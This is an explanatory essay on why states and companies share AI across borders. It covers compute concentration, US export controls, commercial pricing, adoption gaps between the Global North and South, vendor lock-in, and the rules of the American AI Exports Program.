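# Why states share AI with other states: commercial, economic and political motives and the agreements they produce

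## What can be shared, and how sharing differs from trade and aid

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China. Building and running these systems takes specialised chips, large data centres, huge amounts of data and people who know how to train models, and most countries have little of any of these. Researchers call the countries that host the leading companies "frontier AI states" and the chips and data-centre capacity "compute". US and Chinese leaders both describe leadership in AI as a national priority. These states and their companies still share AI with other countries, although it is scarce and a rival might also use it. They sell chips, rent out computing time, publish models for anyone to download, train foreign engineers and sometimes give money. Their motives vary from deal to deal. Some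 providers want profit, others want allies or safety promises, and a few think sharing is fair.

Sharing AI with other states is usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines it as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the economic or wider social benefits of AI. This leaves out the spread of AI that happens because companies look for customers abroad. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise separates passive distribution through markets from deliberate mechanisms. Whether markets alone would be enough is disputed. The GovAI report's 2024 forerunner, *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, referred in its definition to "the spread of AI's benefits" rather than access to them. That is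 a stricter test, because a provider can open access to a service that hardly anyone in the receiving country can use.

Benefit sharing overlaps with the older ideas of trade and aid. In trade, the buyer pays the going price, and the seller needs no further reason to sell. In aid, a donor gives money, goods or services free or below cost, for the stated purpose of improving the recipient's welfare. A loan can combine elements of both, as when a government lends a foreign ministry the money to buy chips from the lender's own industry. The loan counts as benefit sharing under the GovAI definition because the ministry gets access it could not otherwise have afforded, and it is also plainly a way to sell more chips. An unassisted sale at full price falls outside the definition, at least on a strict reading. It is still the natural baseline, because the benefit of a discount, loan or gift can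 only be measured against the price the recipient would have paid.

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that "sharing" may describe what is really dependence, and that "benefits" obscures the fact that some of the profits come from extraction. Their warning about these words is fair, but judging whether a particular arrangement is bad requires looking at what the recipient ends up with.

### How scarce compute is, and what an export control does

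Compute is the scarcest of the ingredients and the easiest to count. The AI Index from Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of it, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Most of that capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves under a fifth for all other countries. The group drew these October 2026 figures from customs records. Its older count, which added up the performance of known chip clusters as of May 2025, put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15%.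 Any figure for China has a wide margin of error, because smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The group's middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

A country can have a large data centre on its soil and own none of the chips inside, because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The "provider" in a sharing deal is therefore usually both a company that owns what is being shared and a government that decides whether it may leave the country.

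Governments decide what can be shared through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or services abroad without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the items to be controlled. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS reviews licence applications under a stated policy, which may be to presume refusal or to judge each case on its merits. The buyer's nationality can matter more than the delivery address. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that supplying advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China requires a licence, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere.

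These rules change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system and controlled some model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally repealed most of it only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The replacement, in force since November 19, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. To cover rented computing, it also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US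 arms embargo. As recently as April 2026, Epoch AI described renting foreign-based chips to Chinese customers as generally legal.

### What a provider can pass on

Dennis and colleagues sort what can be shared by its place in the AI value chain, which runs from inputs through finished systems to profits. A provider can share the resources for developing AI, access to existing AI, or the money AI earns.

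Development resources are compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. A country that has them can train its own model, adapt an existing one to a language that the big companies neglect, or run a model on its own terms. Compute is attractive to share because it has many uses. But each resource is of little use without the others. Chips sit unused without engineers and electricity, and a published training recipe doesn't help a laboratory that cannot afford the training. Skilled people may also leave the country. Reportedly only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still working there in 2022, so people trained on a scholarship may end up working for companies in the country that funded it.

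A provider cannot take back skills or published methods once it has shared them. A cloud company can cut off rented computing time at once, or scale it up and down as it likes. Chips that have crossed a border are much harder to reclaim, but their owner will want newer ones in a few years, which gives the provider leverage. The November 2026 rule uses this leverage by giving data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to get a licence to continue, or else "face future export restrictions".

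Access to finished systems comes in several forms. A person can use an application such as a chatbot. A business can use an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send requests to a model over the internet while the model stays on the owner's machines. A developer can also publish a model's weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power run and alter a copy. Such open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

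Access spares the recipient the cost of developing a model, which is its great advantage. It still requires a connection, a device and somebody able to pay. Two billion people have no internet access, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, point out. Dennis and colleagues give 37% as the share of people in Sub-Saharan Africa who were online in 2023, and one study from the region that they cite found 47% of city dwellers connected against 12% in the countryside. Price matters as well. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in January 2025 wherever the customer lived, and a year of that came to at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. (The price of a given amount of use through an API has been falling fast, so the barrier is lower for a developer who builds one service for many people.)

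A government can quickly cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model, but it cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An analysis in Lawfare calls it the first time that the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. At the end of the month, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored global access to Fable, Fortune (2026) reported. Customers abroad had done nothing to cause either decision.

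A state can also share a model's weights with selected organisations without making them public. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint AI project among American allies, considers giving the weights of the resulting model to licensed organisations in each member country. These organisations would adapt the model and offer API access in their own countries. Member countries would then no longer depend on access that could be cut off from the United States, but a security failure at any one licence holder could expose the weights.

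Finally, financial proceeds could be a portion of AI companies' profits, of the taxes on those profits or of the companies' shares. Money is the most flexible thing to receive because a government can spend it on chips or on clinics. However, it raises awkward questions about who distributes it within the recipient country. It also cannot buy what nobody will sell, so a ministry with a full budget but no export licence cannot get advanced chips. A donor can rarely recover money it has paid, but it can stop future payments.

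| What passes | What the recipient can do | What else it needs | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train, adapt and run models | Electricity, a data centre, engineers | Hardly, but it can refuse the next shipment |
| Rented compute | The same, within the provider's terms | Internet, engineers | Yes, at once |
| Data, skills, training methods | Build and adapt models | Compute | No |
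| Applications and API access | Use a finished model or build products on it | Internet, devices, money for fees | Yes, at once |
| Open-weight models | Run and alter a copy | Compute, engineers | No |
| Money | Buy whatever is for sale | Institutions that can spend it well | Only payments still to come |

The rows interact. For example, a start-up might download an open-weight model and run it on rented foreign servers. The provider can switch off those servers at short notice, even though nobody can take back the model.

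### Why providers share

Dennis and colleagues put the motives into three groups. The first is economic growth and development in low- and middle-income countries, including help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. They describe both as altruistic. The third is geopolitical. A frontier AI state may share to draw other countries into safety agreements, make them less eager to race, improve everyone's defences (against cyberattacks, for instance), or win partners and markets.

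This grouping captures the reasons people give when they call for sharing, but it is less useful for sorting actual deals because profit has no group of its own. The wish to sell more abroad is listed under geopolitical motives, along with the wish for safety agreements, although the two lead to very different contracts. A company that wants sales will avoid any condition that might put the customer off, whereas a state that wants safety commitments shares AI in order to get such conditions accepted.

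A finer scale arranges deals by what the provider gets in return. At one end is the sale at market price, which brings in cash on delivery. Promoted exports come next. The customer still buys, but the seller's government supports the sale because it hopes to gain market share and influence later. The US export programme, for example, offers selected companies faster licence reviews, priority access to federal credit and diplomatic support abroad (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). In barter, the recipient gives something other than the purchase price, such as investment, energy or minerals. In aid, the provider receives little or no payment. In a safety bargain, the recipient accepts rules on how it develops or uses AI, and it gets access for as long as it keeps them. At the far end are shared gains, where a leading state promises others part of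 its future wealth or technology so that they have less reason to race against it. In return the leading state gets their restraint, which may be years away and hard to observe.

Aid fits this order least well, because transfers that look identical can have different motives. One donor may expect votes at the United Nations, while another believes the recipient has a right to the help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the strongest form of the second view, that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. The proposal for an allied AI project mentions this argument but notes that many international agreements look more like deals. Its example is the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which richer countries promise benefits in exchange for access to poorer countries' genetic resources. But Wiaterek and Snoeij, who look at how such promises have worked in global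 health, conclude that the countries supplying the genetic material usually fail to receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products.

### Motive, legal form and effect

Much confusion about sharing comes from failing to separate the provider's motive, the legal form and the effect on the recipient. The motive is the provider's reason for acting. The legal form is the kind of arrangement it uses, such as a sale, a loan, a public licence or a grant. The effect is what the recipient can newly do and what it has come to depend on. One of these can't be safely inferred from another. A gift may serve the provider's own interests, a sale may be meant to help the recipient, and well-meant sharing may not help, as four simple cases show.

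Since January 2026, Chinese companies have been able to buy some advanced American chips, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To protect American customers, the seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it ships of the same product to users in the United States. The buyer must also screen out unauthorised remote users. The seller charges full price and its motive is revenue, but the buyer gets hardware that it can run for years in a country that is short of it. Few charitable programmes do as much for technological self-determination.

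A subsidised cloud contract looks generous, but its motive and effect can be hard to judge. A frontier AI state might pay half the bill so that start-ups in a low-income country can rent computing time from one of its companies. The start-ups can then begin work at once without buying hardware. An outsider could not tell from the contract alone whether the paying government wants to support development, gain market share or keep out a rival's cloud. If the start-ups are free to move their work elsewhere, the subsidy has made it cheaper for them to start. But Dennis and colleagues warn of arrangements that require the recipient to use only the provider's cloud or forbid it to develop competing models. Under such terms, the same subsidy would lock the start-ups in as customers.

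A free open-weight release involves no deal between states. A company publishes a model under a licence open to the public, and people in countries it never considered download and use it. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times in all. The Indian government has made open-source models a core part of its national AI programme. The company may have wanted to attract developers or weaken a competitor, but its reasons matter little to recipients afterwards, because their copies keep working even if the company keeps its next model closed. For the same reason, nobody can withdraw the model from a user who means harm.

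A state that receives a cash grant without conditions can spend it on whatever it needs most, which may well be power lines rather than AI. If the donor requires the recipient to spend the money on the donor's own chips and cloud services, which economists call tied aid, much of it returns to the donor's country. The grant then resembles export promotion, even though it is still labeled a grant in the agreement.

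Real deals also tend to have several motives, partly because the provider is seldom a single actor. Dennis and colleagues recommend digital infrastructure as a low-risk way to help poorer countries, and add that building it may win the frontier AI states a larger share of those markets. In the subsidised cloud contract, the company may want customers, the aid agency that pays may want development, and the foreign ministry may want an ally, and all three can sign in good faith. Because nobody can observe motives directly, the terms of a deal are better evidence of them than speeches are. For example, a discount that lapses when the customer buys a competitor's chips suggests that the provider wants market share, and a duty to admit inspectors suggests that it wants safety.

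Mixed motives cause little trouble until they conflict. When BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 rule, it said it was committed both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. The June order against Anthropic served the security aim but directly harmed the commercial one. An industry source told Axios that if people believe Washington could disable a model overseas, foreign customers "will have a harder time committing to purchasing US-made AI".

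## Selling AI at market prices

AI most often crosses borders because companies want to sell it. They look for customers everywhere without being asked, because they have to pay for chips, data centres, researchers and training before they sell anything. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that the biggest American AI companies will spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Once a model exists, each additional user adds very little cost. A subscriber in Nairobi therefore helps to pay off the same investment as a subscriber in Chicago, as long as the fee exceeds the cost of answering that person's questions.

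Foreign markets are also growing. Dennis and colleagues point out that rising incomes and populations make many developing countries important markets in their own right, and that software spreads across borders more easily than machinery. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, according to the World Bank, middle-income countries accounted for half. By comparison, poorer countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones began using it, and computers and the internet about 20 years after.

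### Charging less where people earn less

A company that sells worldwide can raise its profits by charging less where incomes are lower, which is called differential pricing. Suppose that serving a subscriber costs $3 a month. In a rich country, 100 people will pay $20. In a poor country, two people will pay $20 and another 98 will pay only $5. If the company charges $20 everywhere, it earns $1,700 a month above its serving costs in the rich country and $34 in the poor one. If it cuts the price to $5 in the poor country alone, it earns $200 there, and 98 more people get the service. If it cuts the price to $5 everywhere, its earnings in the rich country fall from $1,700 to $200.

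When Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Netflix and Microsoft already charged different prices in different regions, but no leading AI developer did. One obstacle is that customers in rich countries can use a virtual private network to appear to be elsewhere. Another is the cost of serving each customer. If that cost were $6 a month in the example above, the company would lose money on every $5 subscription.

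OpenAI has since moved some way towards regional prices. In August 2025 it launched ChatGPT Go, a plan with fewer features than ChatGPT Plus, in India for 399 rupees (a little under $5) a month. When it launched the plan worldwide in January 2026, it charged $8 a month in the United States. Go is cheaper than Plus partly because it offers less, but the gap between Go's Indian and American prices is true differential pricing.

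A company may also deliberately sell below cost to gain users, hoping to earn the money back once they rely on the product. This is called penetration pricing. Dennis and colleagues suspect that leading AI companies were already doing this, since some reportedly ran at a loss, and doubt that such companies would cut prices much further for poorer countries. OpenAI's offer of a free year of ChatGPT Go to people in India who signed up from November 2025 looks like a clear case. The offer is effectively a gift for that year, funded by the company's investors, but users have no promise about the price in the second year.

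### Why companies publish models for free

The World Bank uses a rule from the economics of technology to explain why a company would give a model away. A firm tends to open up a product when it expects to earn more in neighbouring markets than it loses in the product's own market. Alibaba, for instance, publishes its Qwen models and also rents out cloud computing. Developers who build on Qwen need servers to run it, and Alibaba can rent them those servers. A company that earned money only by selling access to a model would have much less reason to publish it.

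The rule also implies that a company will stop publishing models when doing so no longer serves its commercial interests. Meta released several strong open models, then paused work on the most powerful one, Behemoth, and launched its newer Muse Spark as a proprietary model. The share of newly released "notable" models that are open fell from a peak of 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. These figures count models and don't measure their quality, so they don't show whether the best open models are falling further behind. But poorer countries are relying on a supply of open models that nobody has agreed to maintain.

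Open models help even people who never download one, because companies that sell access to closed models have to keep their prices low or offer something better. The publisher of an open model cannot monitor or stop misuse of downloaded copies.

### The case that markets are enough

If companies do all this for their own reasons, governments may not need to arrange any sharing. Dennis and colleagues treat this as the first challenge to benefit sharing, which they say "may be redundant". The argument is that AI capabilities spread across borders without help, the price of using them falls, and most people can benefit from AI without building their own models. On this view, the benefits will reach poorer countries anyway, and a government that pays to speed them along is wasting its money.

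Good evidence supports each premise, but the conclusion also depends on the easily missed premise that people who can get AI will benefit greatly from it.

### How far AI has spread

More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Microsoft publishes the best-known figures by country. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, while the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, came 21st with 31.3%, so a country can evidently lead in using AI without leading in making it.

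Poorer countries are further behind. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
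| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, which is true in percentage points. The South is gaining users steadily, but proportionally the two groups have grown at nearly the same rate, with the South falling slightly behind at the end.

An average for the whole Global South also hides how low adoption is in the poorest countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found rates below 10% in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. The World Bank, which looked only at ChatGPT, found a much steeper drop between rich and poor countries. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, against 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures cover only people who are already online, so lack of internet access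 cannot fully explain the gap.

Language is probably part of the reason some countries use AI less. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text to train AI on.

All these figures are rough. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on its own products and scales them up to allow for people who use other devices (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also includes anyone who used AI during the period, so a person who asked one question counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

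Chinese open-weight models are the best example of AI spreading without a deal between governments, and their use is the hardest to measure. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen are free to download, and developers anywhere can adapt them to a local language. The World Bank reports that more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries. But the Bank counts China as a developing country, so that total includes DeepSeek's users in China. Download counts are no better as a measure of use, because one download may serve a million people through a local app or never be used.

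Programmers' activity better shows who can use free models. The number of AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, doubled to more than 206,000 in the three years to 2025. India had more AI activity there than any high-income country except the United States. This is good evidence that the redundancy argument holds for India, which has a large software industry, but much weaker evidence that it holds for Malawi.

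### What a subscription costs in a low-income country

AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The World Bank reports that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024, a drop of more than 99%.

This price is for a fixed level of ability, however, and people who want the best current model pay far more. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that a million input tokens and a million output tokens cost about $18 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. That was roughly 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The same amount of text from a model of 2022 quality would have cost about 14 cents, or less than 0.2% of average monthly income in Ethiopia.

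The same test applies to subscriptions. The estimate that ChatGPT Plus costs at least a fifth of a year's income is based on an income of $1,145 per head, which was then the World Bank's ceiling for low-income countries. The table repeats the calculation for the cheaper plan at the same income.

| Plan | Price per month | Price per year | Share of a yearly income of $1,145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, January 2025 | $20 | $240 | 21% |
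| ChatGPT Go at the American price, January 2026 | $8 | $96 | 8% |
| ChatGPT Go at the Indian launch price, August 2025 | about $4.60 | about $55 | 5% |

The cheapest paid ChatGPT plan therefore went from costing about 20% of a year's income to roughly 5% to 8%. The drop came from a new, more limited plan, not a cut in the price of Plus. India isn't a low-income country, so the last row shows what people in a low-income country would pay if they got the Indian price. Even 5% is a lot for a household that spends most of its money on food. To bring the cost down to 1% of income, a company would have to charge about 95 cents a month.

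Free versions may be all that many people need, although companies limit how much anyone can use them. A shared service can also reach people for much less money than individual subscriptions. Rori, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full extra year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars each. A school system in a poor country can afford AI at that price. Few pupils could pay for it themselves, though, so a ministry or donor has to want the service enough to fund it.

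Prices may not keep falling. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the three largest companies hold over 60% of the market for access to models through APIs, and it warns that such concentration can let firms charge more than a competitive market would allow. The World Bank also considers vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as the data centres, the model and the application. It says integration can lower prices by removing the mark-up at each stage, but can also lock customers in, especially if only a few suppliers survive.

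### Using AI without building it

The strongest of the three premises is that most countries need not build their own models. "They do not need large models or big data centers," World Bank chief economist Indermit Gill said in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The Bank advises countries to adopt finished AI first, then adapt it to local conditions, and only later, if at all, try to advance the technology. The UN panel similarly found in its November 2026 brief on capacity-building that developing frontier models is not the only route (UN Innovation Network, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*).

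Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that heavy public debt leaves most developing-country governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, but that adopting AI is within their reach.

AI that works well in one place can fail in another unless it is adapted. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of nurses' pictures because the lighting in their clinics didn't match that in its training data. Fixing such faults costs far less than training a large model, but it still takes local data, some compute and people who know the local conditions. A foreign company will do the work where it expects enough paying customers. Elsewhere, local developers have to do it, and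 the models they build on go out of date. The World Bank thinks outdated models matter most in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers may have newer ones.

Buying AI from abroad can also reduce a country's control over the technology in ways users may not notice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards, its safeguards and how well it fits local needs. The redundancy argument is about benefits to users. It does not address the case for sharing AI for the sake of self-determination, because a country may have millions of satisfied users and still have no say in the technology.

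### From access to benefit

The unstated premise, that access brings benefit, is the weakest. The UN panel treats access as only the first step, which "does not by itself generate economic value". Firms and public bodies then have to adopt AI by building it into their daily work, and after that it has to spread through the economy.

In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and has saved thousands from preventable blindness. This was possible because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients the AI identified. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but only the businesses that were already doing well benefited, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

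Surveys of firms are more encouraging. The World Bank found that, on average, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of firms in the United States, a small gap for such a new technology. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves.

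The Bank expects advanced economies to gain more from AI than developing countries. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s by 2.4 percentage points in advanced economies, from 1.2% to 3.6% a year, and by 0.8 points in developing countries, from 4.1% to 4.9%. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains to advanced economies adopting AI much more widely. Much of the rest presumably comes from differences in the kind of work people do, since today's AI helps an accountant more than a farm labourer.

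The redundancy argument is about half right. Markets already bring usable AI to most middle-income countries, and a government that pays to speed up the adoption of a popular chatbot there may well be paying for something that would have happened anyway. Markets have delivered much less in the poorest countries, often for reasons that have little to do with AI. In rural Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection. A donor who wants these pupils to benefit from AI might do best to fund electricity and internet access first.

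### The terms of a commercial sale

A company with millions of customers cannot bargain with each of them, so it offers a standard contract. The customer pays in advance, accepts the company's rules on use and can leave at the end of the month. The company can usually change the price or withdraw the product just as easily. Large buyers such as banks and ministries may negotiate better terms, but they too buy a service for a fixed period.

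Sales rarely come with political conditions, because a company selling subscriptions has no use for a country's vote at the United Nations or its signature on a safety agreement. Where the law allows, companies will even sell chips to buyers in a rival state. Most of the conditions that do appear come from the seller's own government, through export controls. Because the company has no interest in the recipient's politics, a sale is less intrusive than many gifts, which appeals to recipients that value their independence.

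The drawback is that the company serves only people who can pay, or who may be able to pay later. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, which it counts as electricity, an internet connection and a computing device. No AI company can profitably supply all three to sell a subscription for a few dollars. Many people who do have a phone and a signal speak a language that the models handle badly. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and the UN panel reports an estimate that over 1,000 of them now have enough speakers online and enough data to be included meaningfully in AI systems. Collecting text and testing a model in a new language is a fixed cost, just as training is. A company can spread that cost over hundreds of millions of customers for English, but for Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, it would have to recover the money from a small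 number of people who can afford very little.

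## Government support for AI exports

Companies already sell AI abroad wherever they expect a profit. The usual economic argument for spending public money to help them is that a sale can be worth more to the seller's country than to the seller. An American cloud company deciding whether to build a data centre in Nairobi considers only its own likely profit, not the extra work for its suppliers at home or the advantage to Washington if Kenyan ministries run on American rather than Chinese systems. Suppose the company expects to lose $5 million on the project, and the US government values those wider benefits at $20 million. The company won't build the data centre unless somebody covers its loss. The government could pay it $6 million to do so and still gain $14 million by its own valuation.

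In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), American officials said AI exports would bring new markets, "high-value U.S. jobs", closer ties with allies and a world that builds on American standards. Keeping China out of those markets is another motive, and probably the strongest. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), a submission to the government from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that if Chinese AI spread widely, Beijing would gain new ways to spy on and pressure other countries. American companies would also lose customers they depend on, since Google and Microsoft earn roughly half their revenue abroad.

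A government that mainly wants jobs will support whichever sale uses the most American labour, even if the buyer is a close ally that would never have bought from China. A government that mainly wants to keep China out will look for undecided countries and may accept a loss to win them. The jobs motive is weaker for AI than for exports such as aircraft, because the leading chips come from Taiwan and a finished data centre employs people in the buyer's country.

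### How an early sale could become lasting influence

The case for keeping a rival out rests on lock-in, which means that customers stay with a supplier because switching is too expensive. If a country buys its first large AI system from American companies, the argument goes, it will buy the next one from them too, and its engineers and neighbours will adopt the same technology. The American government would then have influence that outlasts the original contract, though each step in this argument can be challenged.

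The world has yet to buy most of the AI hardware it will use. If global computing capacity kept growing at its recent pace, the chips running today would make up less than a tenth of the total in two years. A supplier that loses the first contract will therefore have many chances to bid for later ones. This is a reason to doubt what CNAS argues, that the United States has only a narrow window to win over countries that are making basic choices about AI now.

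A competing offer is worth little if switching suppliers is too expensive. For example, a ministry might pay an American cloud company $10 million a year and be offered the same service by a Chinese company for $8 million. If moving its data, rewriting its software and retraining its staff would cost $5 million, the ministry would need two and a half years to recover that cost, so it would stay if it plans only two years ahead. In general, a customer gains by switching only if the total savings exceed the one-off cost of moving. The existing supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than its rivals and keep the customer. A rival, including a state-backed one, could win the customer by offering to pay for the move.

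How easily a customer can switch suppliers depends on what it bought. A model accessed through an API is easy to replace. Several companies, including DeepSeek, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so changing models may take a few lines of code and a round of testing. A cloud platform is much harder to leave when it holds years of records, has passed a government's security checks and is the only one the staff know how to use.

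Customers sometimes leave a foreign supplier even when they depend on it. The online policy journal Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* gives the example of France, which put its government Health Data Hub on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Critics worried for years that the US government might get access to the data, and France eventually switched to a domestic supplier. Its reason was political, and its dependence on Microsoft, which was supposed to keep it as a customer, contributed to the decision.

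Shared standards are supposed to help a supplier keep its market. If engineers across a region learn to write software for Nvidia's chips, new buyers have a reason to choose Nvidia because the skills and programs already exist. This effect is strong for chips but weaker for AI as a whole, since Chinese open-weight models can run on American hardware. CNAS reports that Chinese open-weight models now outperform American open-weight models in many languages, including less common ones, so a developer using an American-built data centre may have good reason to choose a Chinese model such as Qwen.

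CNAS also advises American companies to adopt interoperable standards, so that customers aren't tied to a single vendor. This advice is in tension with its hope of an "enduring advantage" for exporters from the United States and its allies. The US government can accept a customer's move from one American company to another, even if the company that loses the customer can't, but the same standards will often make it easier to switch to a Chinese supplier too.

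The step from market share to political influence is the hardest to establish. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, suggests two ways it might happen. Washington could let a country have restricted chips only if it also bought American models and applications, or could offer concessions on other issues to a country that turned down Chinese systems. Such leverage works as long as the customer has no good alternative, but each use gives other customers a reason to find one. GPPi observes that digital sovereignty has become a more urgent concern in Europe since Washington announced its export plans.

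The closest precedent is the American campaign against Chinese equipment in 5G mobile networks, which had mixed results according to GPPi. The United States pressed other governments to exclude Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, arguing that Beijing could use its equipment for spying. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The campaign achieved less elsewhere, and an article in Just Security warns of a repeat in which Chinese AI becomes embedded across the developing world.

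This history is mixed evidence for lock-in. Many countries kept the Huawei equipment they had bought early, as the argument predicts, but Britain chose to remove working equipment, which shows that a determined government will pay to switch. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment to offer in Huawei's place, whereas its companies have the strongest AI products. On balance, it is reasonable to expect lock-in for data centres and government clouds but not for models.

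### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, ordering the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which bundle hardware, data systems, models, security and applications into a single offer. Buyers with little expertise can get a working system from one group of sellers, while those with more expertise can take only the parts they want.

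The department invited proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026. The rules appear in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing group of companies that offers all five layers under the leadership of an American firm. It has to name at least one target market but needs no actual buyer. The other main rules concern where the technology comes from:

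- **Hardware.** The department presumes that a package is American enough if US content makes up at least 51% of the hardware's value. It counts value from manufacturing in the United States, which could be a difficult test for servers full of chips from Taiwan. The threshold is flexible, however. A package that misses it may still qualify, and one that meets it may still fail.
- **Models.** American persons or companies must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model can also qualify if an American-owned company adapts, deploys and supports it.
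- **Countries of concern.** No consortium may include an open-weight model from a developer in a "country of concern", or one that such a country controls. In practice this means China, and GPPi notes that it excludes DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Companies from these countries can't take part as members, subcontractors or local partners either.
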